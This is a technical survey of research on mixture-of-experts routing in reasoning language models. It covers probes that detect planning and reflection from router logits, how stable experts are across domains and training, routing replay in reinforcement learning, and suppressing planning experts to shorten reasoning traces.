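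The main probes classify a whole segment from the average of its tokens' router logits. This works much better than predicting a behaviour for each token and taking a vote, which scored only 0.608 in layer 12. If errors on different tokens were independent, voting should have removed many of them, so the probe probably makes the same error on most tokens in the segments it misclassifies.

The last token alone scored 0.702, almost as much as the average over the segment. Many segments presumably end in a full stop, so the router's scores for a full stop must vary with the preceding text. Part of the result may also come from the punctuation itself, since a question mark at the end of a segment strongly suggests reflection.

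### Whether the probe relies on wording

To check how much of the probe's success comes from wording, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on simpler descriptions of each segment, with the same neighbouring context for each:

| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Router logits | 0.709 |
| Input embeddings | 0.624 |
| Word statistics (TF-IDF) | 0.566 |
| Position in the trace | 0.124 |

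Input embeddings represent tokens as lists of numbers before the first layer, so they contain the words but none of the model's processing of them. TF-IDF counts the words in a segment and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. Position alone is almost useless, which makes sense if the model returns to planning and checking throughout the trace.

The router's lead of 8.5 points over the embeddings shows that the probe uses more than the words themselves. But words alone account for most of its performance, and part of the reason may be the labelling instructions. The prompt for GPT-5.5 lists "Let's" and "First, we need to" as signals of planning, "Hmm, wait." as an example of reflection, and "Done." as an example of conclusion, so some of the link between wording and behaviour is built into the labels.

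Neither text classifier is strong, because TF-IDF ignores word order and embeddings don't capture how a word relates to the words around it. GPT-5.5 assigned every label from the text alone, so a good enough text classifier could in principle reproduce the labels almost perfectly. A small language model trained to label the segments would be a stronger baseline to compare with the router. If it scored well above 0.709, the router's lead over word statistics would be weak evidence that recognising these behaviours requires routing.

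Wang and colleagues also tested how much depends on a segment's opening words. They took segments with at least six tokens and averaged the router logits over different parts:

| Tokens in the average | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole segment | 0.693 |
| First five tokens only | 0.626 |
| Everything after the first five | 0.677 |

The score barely drops when the first five tokens are excluded, so the probe doesn't depend on the routing of opening words like "Wait" or "Let me". Later tokens, such as "correct" in a conclusion or a run of digits in a calculation, can still reveal the behaviour.

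Dropping the first five tokens from the average removes their scores but not their influence on later scores. By the sixth token, attention has carried information about the first five into the hidden state, and the router's scores can reflect it. To remove that influence, a researcher would have to delete or replace the opening words and run the model again. A paraphrase that changed the phrasing throughout but kept the behaviour would be better still.

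In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that routing depends on context. They generated 64 responses to each problem and matched each response to those with the most similar routing at the same token. At the marker that ends a Qwen response, fewer than 5 per cent of the matches came from a different problem. At the markers that open gpt-oss's final answer, fewer than 1 per cent came from a different reasoning-effort setting (low, medium or high).

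However, Chen and colleagues recorded the routing while the model was predicting the shared token, when it was still processing the previous one. In the Qwen test, that previous token could differ between problems. The gpt-oss result is cleaner because the final answer opens with a fixed sequence of three markers, so when the model predicts the second or third marker, the token it is processing doesn't vary between responses. The effort setting is in the prompt, so it can evidently affect routing thousands of tokens later. These results show that routing contains information beyond the current word, but because Chen and colleagues don't label behaviours, they don't show that this information is about planning or checking.

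The labels are the other weak point. Wang and colleagues used a single annotator, GPT-5.5, and report no measure of how well it agrees with people. They acknowledge that some boundaries are ambiguous, especially for a sentence that both expresses a doubt and proposes a check. Without an agreement figure, the probe's macro-F1 of 0.73 is hard to judge. The probe is about as good as the labels allow if two careful people would also agree only to that extent, but it misses a lot if they would agree almost perfectly.

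GPT-5.5 could also use text that came after a segment, which the router could not. Whether a line is an intermediate result or the final answer may only become clear later, so some of the probe's errors may have occurred because the text needed to decide the label didn't exist yet when the router ran.

### Backtracking on its own

Because reflection includes both checking a result and revising it, the probe could score well without distinguishing between them. Other annotation schemes separate the two. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels a step "Verify" if the model double-checks something without abandoning its path, and "Backtrack" if the model recognises an error or a dead end, rejects the current branch and goes back.

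Backtracking in this strict sense may be rare. In *ReasonOps* (2026), which uses the word more broadly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,294 backtracking events on difficult science questions. The reasoning model only re-checked a single calculation or claim in 85.4 per cent of events. It reopened part of the problem in 12.8 per cent and abandoned its strategy in 1.6 per cent, or about 21 events.

If the Qwen3-30B-A3B traces are similar, most reflection segments are local checks, and perhaps 16 in 1,000 belong to a change of strategy. A probe that missed all 16 could still find 98.4 per cent of the reflection segments, so the failure would barely lower its score.

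The best evidence that backtracking has its own internal signal comes from hidden states rather than routing. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, presents two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire reports that the autoencoders learned features for behaviours such as backtracking, but it shows a curated selection of features, and its steering examples concern division and answering quickly rather than backtracking. The post is therefore evidence that the features are associated with backtracking, but it doesn't measure how reliably a feature detects backtracking or whether the router responds to it.

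*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examines an 8-billion-parameter model without experts, which DeepSeek trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. It identifies features that make the word "wait" more or less likely. Causal tests linked these features to several reasoning patterns, including restarting from the beginning, recalling prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. So hidden states can differ between kinds of reconsideration that all start with the same word.

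In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction for backtracking in the activations of a base model, which had not yet been trained to reason. Adding this direction to the activations of the reasoning model built on that base model caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model's activations did not.

Ward and colleagues' method suggests a simple test for routing. If $v$ is a backtracking direction in an MoE model's hidden state, adding it changes the router logits by about $Wv$, where $W$ is the router's weight matrix. Calculating $Wv$ for each layer would show which experts' scores would rise. If $Wv$ were close to zero, the router in that layer would hardly respond to $v$.

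Published routing studies don't seem to have isolated backtracking yet. Zhang, Gao and Mitra (2026) probably come closest in *SAEM*. They wanted to predict which experts a model will need next, so that a computer with limited memory can load them in time. They split traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5 into stages at phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Instead". For each stage, they calculated how often each expert ran, then measured how similar consecutive stages were, with 100 per cent meaning identical proportions.

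Zhang and colleagues write that different stages activate distinct subsets of experts, but the average similarity between neighbouring stages was 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model and the set of problems. This similarity is useful for loading experts, but it suggests that a change of approach alters routing only slightly.

Even the small difference is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between two halves of the same stage. The stages are also long, with a median of 271 tokens in one set of traces, so each one probably mixes planning, execution and checking. "Alternatively" marks a new approach, but the model may not have rejected the old one. The scheme with separate labels for Verify and Backtrack would usually label such a sentence as a proposal rather than as either of those.

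### The reasoning phase and the answer phase

The switch from reasoning to the final answer is easier to label than any of the six behaviours, because most reasoning models mark it explicitly. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) compared the two phases in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer. They had the model translate 878 programs from C++ to Python and recorded how often each expert ran in the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer.

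During reasoning, the model used much of the expert pool at low to moderate levels. During the answer, routing was sparser and more experts were inactive. Some experts ran mainly in one phase, but many formed a core shared by both, and Sharma and colleagues stress that the model doesn't divide cleanly into reasoning experts and answering experts. They describe these patterns only qualitatively. They also didn't remove any of the experts that favoured reasoning, so they don't claim that the model needs those experts to reason.

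The task could also explain the difference. The answers were Python code, while a reasoning trace about code is likely to contain a lot of English. Routing depends heavily on the token, and code uses a narrower vocabulary, so the answers might have activated fewer experts even if routing had nothing to do with reasoning. A better comparison would use problems whose reasoning and answers look alike, such as mathematics problems where the model writes out a solution after the reasoning trace.

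In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) report a similar pattern for the same model in mathematics. They split each trace into steps at line breaks and counted the different experts that ran in each step. The count rose in the middle of the trace and fell towards the final answer. When they mapped the steps by routing similarity, the set-up and final-answer steps formed separate clusters at the extremes.

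The length of the steps could produce much of this pattern. A one-token step can use only 8 experts per layer, and each further token can add more. If the router picked 8 of 256 experts at random for every token, the expected number of different experts in a step of $T$ tokens would be

$$256 \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^T\right)$$

or about 38 for 5 tokens and 120 for 20. Real routing repeats experts more often than this, but short lines at the start and end of a trace would still lower the count there.

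The pattern also varies between models. Tsao and colleagues found that in Gemma 4 the count fell steadily over the trace, with no rise in the middle. They propose that routers work like an efficient code, using few experts for common operations and more for rare ones. In two models, the rarer an operation was, the more experts it used, but this ranking covers only four types of operation, which a keyword classifier assigned. Four items would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the opposite trend.

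The model's internal state may change a few words after the tag that separates the phases, rather than at the tag itself. More than 95 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire found that steering failed if it started at the first token of the trace, and worked only if it started after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". It also found that the active features differed strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and that this opening grouped with the prompt. Goodfire suspects that the model treats these stock phrases as part of the prompt. An equivalent check for routing would test whether expert use changes at the tag or a few words later.

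Routing at the end of the reasoning also contains information about which answer the model will give. Chen and colleagues recorded the routing at the marker that opens the answer, before the model had written any of it. From the 64 responses to each problem, they picked one whose routing closely resembled that of many others. The chosen responses were correct on 71.1 per cent of mathematics and science questions, compared with 66.3 per cent for a random response and 73.6 per cent for a majority vote over the written answers. The method tends to find the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. In a controlled test, a similar version did worse than random selection when only a minority of the responses were correct.

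## How stable the link between experts and behaviours is

Experts that run unusually often while a model plans its solutions to algebra problems may not do so when the model writes code, after further training, or when the model runs on different software. Researchers have measured stability across all three changes, but they have used behaviour labels only when comparing types of task.

### Across subjects

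The most direct test is in *Routes of Reasoning*. Wang and colleagues collected 1,980 traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 330 from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets cover mathematics, and the others cover code, science, general knowledge and common sense. After labelling the traces with the six behaviours, they gave each expert $e$ in a layer a risk difference for every behaviour $b$ and dataset $d$:

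$$a(e) = P(e \text{ selected} \mid b, d) - P(e \text{ selected} \mid d)$$

An expert that runs on 6 per cent of a dataset's tokens and on 20 per cent of its planning tokens has a risk difference of 0.14 for planning. The formula subtracts the expert's average rate in the same dataset, so running often on code does not by itself raise an expert's risk difference.

The score is still biased towards experts that run often. An expert whose rate rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent scores only 0.045, although it runs ten times as often as usual, while one whose rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent scores 0.15. As a result, the ten highest-scoring experts for planning, reflection and conclusion account for 15 to 23 per cent of the layer's routing, compared with 7.8 per cent for ten average experts.

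The 128 risk differences for one behaviour in one dataset form a profile. In layer 12, the correlation was 0.729 between profiles for the same behaviour and −0.107 between profiles for different behaviours. The negative value can arise even if behaviours don't compete for experts, because an expert that runs more than average during planning must run less than average during something else. With six equally common and equally distinctive behaviours, this constraint alone would give an average correlation of −0.2 within a dataset.

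Wang and colleagues picked layer 12 because it had the largest gap between the two correlations, which makes the result look slightly better than it would in a typical layer. However, layers 24 and 36 had nearly the same gap.

They also compared the ten highest-scoring experts for each behaviour between datasets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.511, which falls between the values for two sets of ten that share six experts (0.43) and seven experts (0.54).

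Two random sets of ten experts out of 128 would share 0.78 experts on average (10 × 10/128), which gives an index of about 0.04. This baseline is too low, because when Wang and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels within each trace and selected the top ten experts again, the index was still 0.202, equivalent to three or four shared experts.

The likely reason is that the same busy experts tend to reach the top ten in every dataset. With shuffled labels, every expert's risk difference should be close to zero, so chance largely decides the top ten, and chance shifts the risk differences of busy experts most. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.49 for an expert that runs on 40 per cent of tokens and 0.14 for one that runs on 2 per cent.

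About half of the six or seven experts that two datasets share would probably be shared even without any link to behaviour. The rest are evidence of a stable association between experts and behaviours. Comparing all six datasets at once is a stricter test than comparing pairs, and for planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether experts chosen on one dataset could identify a behaviour in another. They ranked the new dataset's segments by how often the ten chosen experts ran. Six source datasets, five targets for each and six behaviours gave 180 comparisons per layer. The average AUCs in layer 36 were:

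| Behaviour | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.863 |
| Conclusion | 0.811 |
| Restatement | 0.745 |
| Execution | 0.631 |
| All six behaviours | 0.768 |

A random reflection segment ranks above a random segment of another kind 86 per cent of the time. Execution transfers poorly, perhaps because carrying out a step in a program has little in common with carrying out one in algebra. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for planning, the behaviour that matters most in their steering experiments. If the overall average weights the behaviours equally, planning and fact average about 0.78.

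The probe that used only expert selections transferred less well. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.701 within a dataset to 0.561 on other domains, still far above the 0.096 from always guessing the same label. The same experts seem to matter across subjects, but the best way to combine them varies.

The main doubt is again that the experts may be responding to wording. One model wrote all the traces, and it may use the same stock phrases whatever the subject. When Wang and colleagues ignored the first five tokens of each segment, the AUC fell only to 0.725, but they acknowledge that later words could still reveal the behaviour. They could have tested this by choosing the ten *words* most associated with reflection in one dataset and using them to rank segments in another. If words like "wait" and "check" transferred as well as the experts did, we could learn little about routing from the stability.

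### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Much of a model's routing settles early in pretraining, when it first learns from large amounts of text. Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in OLMoE with what they call router saturation:

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|E_i^{(t)} \cap E_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router selects for token $i$ at checkpoint $t$, $T$ is the final checkpoint, and $N$ is the number of tokens. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so random routing would give 12.5 per cent.

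After 1 per cent of pretraining, saturation had reached about 60 per cent in the most settled layers. At 40 per cent of pretraining, it was up to about 80 per cent, so between one and two of a token's eight experts would still change. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

*FLAME-MoE* (2025) found a similar pattern in its own models. Agreement with the final routing rose sharply in the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70 per cent by the middle of training. The two studies' results differ for the router's first choice, which settled more slowly than the full set of eight in OLMoE but showed higher agreement in FLAME-MoE.

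An expert's role could shift even while it continues to receive mostly the same tokens, because training also changes what the expert computes. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measured how closely an expert's router score matched the strength of its internal response to the same input across eleven OLMoE checkpoints. The correlations declined after 20,000 steps but stayed positive through the last checkpoint at 1.22 million steps.

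After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that expert use in OLMoE stayed about the same through both stages, even though they had turned off the load-balancing loss. But they compared each expert's total use, which can stay the same even when tokens change experts, for example if one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A.

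OLMoE is also not a reasoning model. No published work seems to have compared a base model's routing with that of a reasoning model built on it. A fair comparison would run the same reasoning traces through both, because a base model writing its own text would produce much less planning and checking. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether training for reasoning creates new links between experts and behaviours or mostly makes the model write more of the kinds of text that its routers already sent to different experts.

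### During reinforcement learning

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses to a problem, and a program scores the answers. Each update makes the tokens of successful responses more likely and also changes the routing.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the routing of the same response before and after an update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Roughly 10 per cent of the selected experts changed, or about 38 of the 384 selections for each token.

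The total change over a training run depends on whether the same experts keep changing. If every update replaced a random tenth of the selections, 12 per cent of the original ones would be left after 20 updates. If the same borderline experts kept swapping places, the difference from the original would stay near 10 per cent. Zheng and colleagues do not report the total change over a full run, which anyone reusing an old list of planning experts would need to know.

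Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR2*, report smaller changes in the same model. They compared the routing when a response was recorded with the routing during later updates on that response. At the end of a run with a standard algorithm, the router had selected the same eight experts in 76.9 per cent of cases, where a case is one token in one layer. One expert differed in 19.6 per cent of cases, and two or more differed in the remaining 3.5 per cent. Overall, a little over 3 per cent of selected experts changed, about a third of Zheng and colleagues' figure. The two studies used different training settings, and larger updates would probably change more experts.

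Engineers study these changes because they can disrupt training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a change of experts cuts a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, even if the update taught the model nothing about that token. Zheng and colleagues' alternative, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole response, which they found much more stable. They argue that the probability of a full response doesn't fluctuate drastically when experts change. If so, many of the changes can't have much effect on what the model writes.

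Changes in routing don't always make training collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a GRPO run on an MoE model that collapsed at step 10 and a later 50-step run on the same model that stayed healthy throughout.

### Same weights, different experts

Two programs can select different experts even when they run the same model on the same text. Reinforcement learning exposes this because it normally uses one program to write responses quickly and another to calculate the updates. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order differs between programs, and even within one program it can depend on the hardware or on how many other prompts are in the same batch.

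Top-k selection can turn a rounding difference into a different set of experts. Take the toy layer with $k = 2$ again, but suppose experts 1 and 4 are nearly tied for second place:

| Expert | Logit, first program | Logit, second program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The first program runs experts 2 and 4, and the second runs experts 2 and 1. In both cases, the gate weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (4, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 2), the first program's total is (2.92, 0.54). If expert 1 outputs (0, −2), the second program's total is (2.92, −0.54). Logit differences of at most 0.002 therefore change the output by more than 1. If expert 1 had output (0, 1.8) instead, the second program's total would have been (2.92, 0.48), and the swap would have changed the output by only about 0.05.

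In this layer, a probe that reads logits would receive almost the same input from both programs, but a record of selections would show expert 4 for one and expert 1 for the other. Logits are therefore the safer measure when near-ties are common, though the two programs can still diverge in later layers.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a swap at the boundary usually involves the expert with the lowest gate weight of the eight, and that weight is at most one eighth of the total. Tian and colleagues found that the eighth expert in one OLMoE layer barely improved predictions, which also suggests that most such swaps have little effect.

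Near-ties are common enough to affect almost every token. Ma and colleagues used one program to run Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through the model using another program. About 10 per cent of routing decisions (one per token per layer) differed, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one of the 48 layers.

Expert flips must be concentrated in certain tokens, although *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, describes them as independent across layers and tokens. If each layer had an independent 10 per cent chance of a flip, only 0.6 per cent of tokens would keep the same experts in all 48 layers, but 6 per cent did. It is unknown whether the tokens with more flips are more common in some reasoning behaviours.

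Ma and colleagues' 10 per cent is not the same quantity as the 10 per cent that Zheng and colleagues found after an update. Theirs counts routing decisions in which any expert changed, while Zheng and colleagues count the experts themselves. Converted to a common unit, the results are roughly:

| What changed between two runs on the same text | Changed selections per token, out of 384 |
|---|---|
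| One training update (Zheng and colleagues) | 38 |
| Training updates on a reused response (Dong and colleagues) | 13 |
| Only the software (Ma and colleagues) | 6 |

The last row assumes that only one expert changed in each decision that differed. Based on these figures, rounding alone could explain some of the change that the other two studies attribute to training, if they also compared routing from one program with routing from another.

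Random changes in expert selection weaken an average association only slightly. For example, if an expert runs on 20 per cent of planning tokens and 6 per cent of all tokens, replacing 10 per cent of selections at random, regardless of behaviour, would reduce its risk difference from 0.14 to 0.126. This would have little effect on a profile based on thousands of tokens, but it could invalidate a claim about which expert ran at one particular "Wait". Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by recording selections while the model generated its traces, rather than running the saved text through the model again.

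Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, should cause more flips because it rounds more coarsely. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the Qwen team, describes a stress test in which responses were generated in an 8-bit format and training used a 16-bit one. It reports how far the output probabilities diverged but not how many experts changed. Anyone studying a quantised model would have to measure that directly, for example by comparing its expert selections with the full model's on the same traces.

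### What replaying the experts reveals

Routing replay is the usual remedy for these mismatches. The training software saves the list of selected experts and reuses it instead of letting the router choose again. The Qwen team's original version records which experts the training program selected before an update. Ma and colleagues' version, rollout routing replay, records which experts ran when the model generated the response.

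Replay is a form of expert forcing, so it also tests how much the flips matter. Ma and colleagues measured the difference between the two programs' output probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Replay lowered the divergence from 0.00154 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a comparable model without experts. Tokens with very different probabilities in the two programs also became about ten times rarer. So flips seem to affect a few tokens strongly and most only slightly.

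In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by a smaller 38 per cent in the same model, and rewards changed in the same way with or without it. Some mismatch always remains because replay doesn't reproduce the whole computation. It makes the same experts run, but the hidden states and router logits can still differ, so the gate weights can too (*Stale but Stable*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about whether replay helps training. Ma and colleagues report that it prevents collapse and improves results. In its second paper, the Qwen team found that replay did not help when the model trained only on its newest responses, but was essential when several updates reused the same batch. The team suggests that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short, and their numerical formats too closely matched, to reveal replay's drawbacks.

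Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, argue that replay distorts learning. If the updated router would now select expert 4 but replay insists on expert 1, expert 4 learns nothing from that token. They instead let the router choose freely and discard the 8 per cent of responses whose expert use has changed most. For each layer, they calculate

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_e |u_{\text{old}}(e) - u_{\text{new}}(e)|$$

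where $u(e)$ is expert $e$'s share of all selections in the response, and then average over layers. In training where responses came from slightly outdated versions of the model, this raised average peak accuracy on two sets of competition problems by 4.5 points over replay.

This doesn't establish that their score picks out the harmful responses, because none of the four methods they compare discards the same number of responses at random. The score also uses totals, so it would miss two tokens that swap experts. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B but turned its thinking mode off, so the results don't cover long reasoning traces.

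Their theoretical argument is more useful for interpretability. If two experts produce the same output for a token and have the same gate weight, swapping them leaves every output probability unchanged. Routing can therefore differ without any change in what the model does. Behaviour could also change while the list of experts stays the same, if training has altered the experts themselves.

None of these training studies labels reasoning behaviours, so they can't show whether a planning expert remains one during training. Finding out would require calculating risk differences at several checkpoints of the same run, just as Wang and colleagues calculated them across datasets.

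### Between separately trained models

An expert's number is an arbitrary label. If a developer swaps experts 2 and 4 in one layer, along with the matching rows of the router's matrix $W$, every token still goes to the same networks with the same gate weights. The model's output stays the same, even though the old expert 2 is now expert 4. Similar experts in two models trained from different random starting points would therefore share a number only by chance. Expert 89 in Qwen3-30B-A3B need not resemble the expert 89 that Olson and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1.

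Expert numbers carry over when one model is a further-trained version of another. Expert 89 in DeepSeek-R1 started as expert 89 in the same layer of DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two would be meaningful even if training has changed the expert's role.

A researcher could match experts by function across two models by running the same text through both and pairing the experts that run on the same tokens. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 in each of 40, so they can't be paired one to one. The work of one expert in the first model may also be divided among several in the second. No published study seems to have tried this matching for reasoning models.

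Results that don't depend on how the experts are numbered are easier to compare between models. One option is to train the same kind of probe on each model's routing and compare how well the probes identify planning. Another is to check whether two tokens that share experts in one model also tend to share experts in the other. Measures of overlap within each model, such as the Jaccard index between datasets, can also be compared, but only alongside the overlap expected by chance in each model. Two random sets of ten experts have an average index of about 0.04 in a model with 128 experts and 0.02 in a model with 256.

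In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues selected planning experts separately in four models with different numbers of layers and experts. Suppressing these experts shortened responses in all four models. This suggests that the models have groups of experts with similar effects, but it doesn't match individual experts across models.

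## Shortening reasoning by suppressing planning experts

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues switched off experts associated with planning in four reasoning models. The models wrote a median of 30.4 per cent fewer tokens, with almost no loss of accuracy. Unexpectedly, switching off the experts associated with checking did not reduce the amount of checking.

### How the edit works

The edit comes from SteerMoE, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) developed in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* to make models safer and more faithful to a document. They found experts by comparing how often each one ran on pairs of prompts that showed opposite behaviours. Wang and colleagues kept the edit but used labelled reasoning traces to choose the experts. SteerMoE can also remove experts, unlike RICE, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to amplify them.

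The edit first turns the router logits into log-probabilities:

$$s_i = \log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It then changes the scores of the experts in two chosen sets, $A_+$ for forcing and $A_-$ for suppression:

$$s_i' = \begin{cases} s_{\max} + \epsilon & \text{if } i \in A_+ \\ s_{\min} - \epsilon & \text{if } i \in A_- \\ s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest original scores in the layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin such as 0.01. The model then applies its usual softmax, top-k selection and rescaling to the new scores. Forced experts always run if the researcher forces at most $k$ of them in a layer, and suppressed experts never run if at least $k$ experts are left unsuppressed.

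In the toy layer with six experts and $k = 2$, the edit gives these scores:

| Expert | Router logit | Log-probability | Expert 2 suppressed | Expert 5 forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.12 | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.62 | −3.63 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −3.62 | −3.62 | −3.62 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −1.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.62 | −2.62 | −0.61 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −3.12 | −3.12 | −3.12 |

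When expert 2 is suppressed, expert 1 replaces it. When expert 5 is forced, it replaces expert 4, and the layer runs experts 5 and 2 with weights of about 0.50 each, even though expert 5 had only 7 per cent of the router's probability before the edit.

Fayyaz and colleagues use log-probabilities because logits have different ranges in different models, and they want the margin to have the same effect everywhere. With a softmax router, however, the conversion subtracts the same number from every logit (2.62 in the toy layer), so the same edit to the raw logits would give identical results. The size of the margin matters more. With a margin of 0.01, a forced expert gets 1 per cent more weight than the expert the router scored highest. With a margin of 5, it would get about 148 times as much, and the other selected experts would contribute almost nothing. The margin makes no difference to a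 suppressed expert, which doesn't run either way.

The edit cannot suppress shared experts because the router gives them no score. In the toy layer, a shared expert's output of (1, 1) would still enter the sum after a researcher suppressed expert 2. If a shared expert did part of a model's planning, this method could not remove that part.

### Why forcing is harder to interpret than suppression

Forcing an expert makes it run on tokens where it normally wouldn't and also gives it an unusually large gate weight. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) measured how much the weight matters in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They forced experts that the router tends to select for religious words and recorded how likely the model was to write a religious word next. When the forced expert had a gate weight of 0.55, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.27,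 the effect disappeared. Forcing random experts did not raise the probability at any weight, so the choice of expert mattered too.

In the same model, a router's first choice normally has a gate weight of about 0.42. This implies that SteerMoE's rule would give a single forced expert a weight of roughly 0.3, close to the level at which Athmaram and colleagues found no effect. A forcing experiment with this rule could therefore fail even with the right expert, because its weight is too low.

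A change in probabilities may also leave the text unchanged. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the model to use experts linked to money, money words became 3.6 times as likely as with random experts, but they still made up only about 1 per cent of what the model wrote.

Suppression avoids the problem of inflated weight, but removing one expert may do very little. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that the router had selected without intervention on prompts about religion. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a matched control expert (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.62 to 0.04). They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. Wang and colleagues suppressed much larger sets, such as 200 of the 6,144 layer–expert pairs in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

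### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on MATH500 (500 competition problems), the 2026 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and AICrypto (multiple-choice questions on cryptography). They compared candidate sets of experts on separate development problems, then fixed one set for each model and benchmark. Every set they selected suppresses planning experts. Some sets also appear to include other edits, since the key to the results chart has symbols for reflection and restatement.

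They also tried a system prompt that asked for concise reasoning without unnecessary checks. The table shows changes from the unmodified model, in per cent for tokens and percentage points for accuracy:

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens, prompt | Tokens, steering | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | MATH500 | −27.3 | −32.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | AIME 2026 | +0.6 | −24.9 | −7.3 | +2.2 |
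| Gemma 4 | GPQA-Diamond | −9.1 | −21.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 4 | AICrypto | −18.6 | −44.9 | −0.7 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH500 | −17.4 | −23.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2026 | −5.7 | −22.0 | −1.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −14.0 | −19.8 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AICrypto | −12.1 | −30.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MATH500 | −29.3 | −62.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
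| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AIME 2026 | −12.0 | −18.6 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −16.7 | −23.9 | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AICrypto | −36.0 | −63.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MATH500 | −30.3 | −33.3 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2026 | −10.0 | −30.9 | −5.4 | +3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | −13.2 | −37.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AICrypto | −19.5 | −56.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

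In all 16 settings, steering saved more tokens than the prompt asking for brevity. The median saving was 30.4 per cent with steering and about 15 per cent with the prompt. The difference was small on MATH500 for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. On AIME, the prompt saved little and lowered accuracy in all four models.

The edit shortened reasoning most in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, even though that model has a shared expert the edit can't reach. Wang and colleagues had no development problems on cryptography, so they chose the expert sets for AICrypto using mathematics problems. Those sets still cut tokens on AICrypto by 30 to 63 per cent.

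Steering raised accuracy in 12 settings, left it unchanged in two and lowered it by at most 0.5 points in two. The average change was about +0.9 points. This makes a serious general loss unlikely, but the individual gains are weak evidence of improvement. Eight runs of the 30 AIME problems give 240 responses, so a gain of 2.1 points is only five more correct responses.

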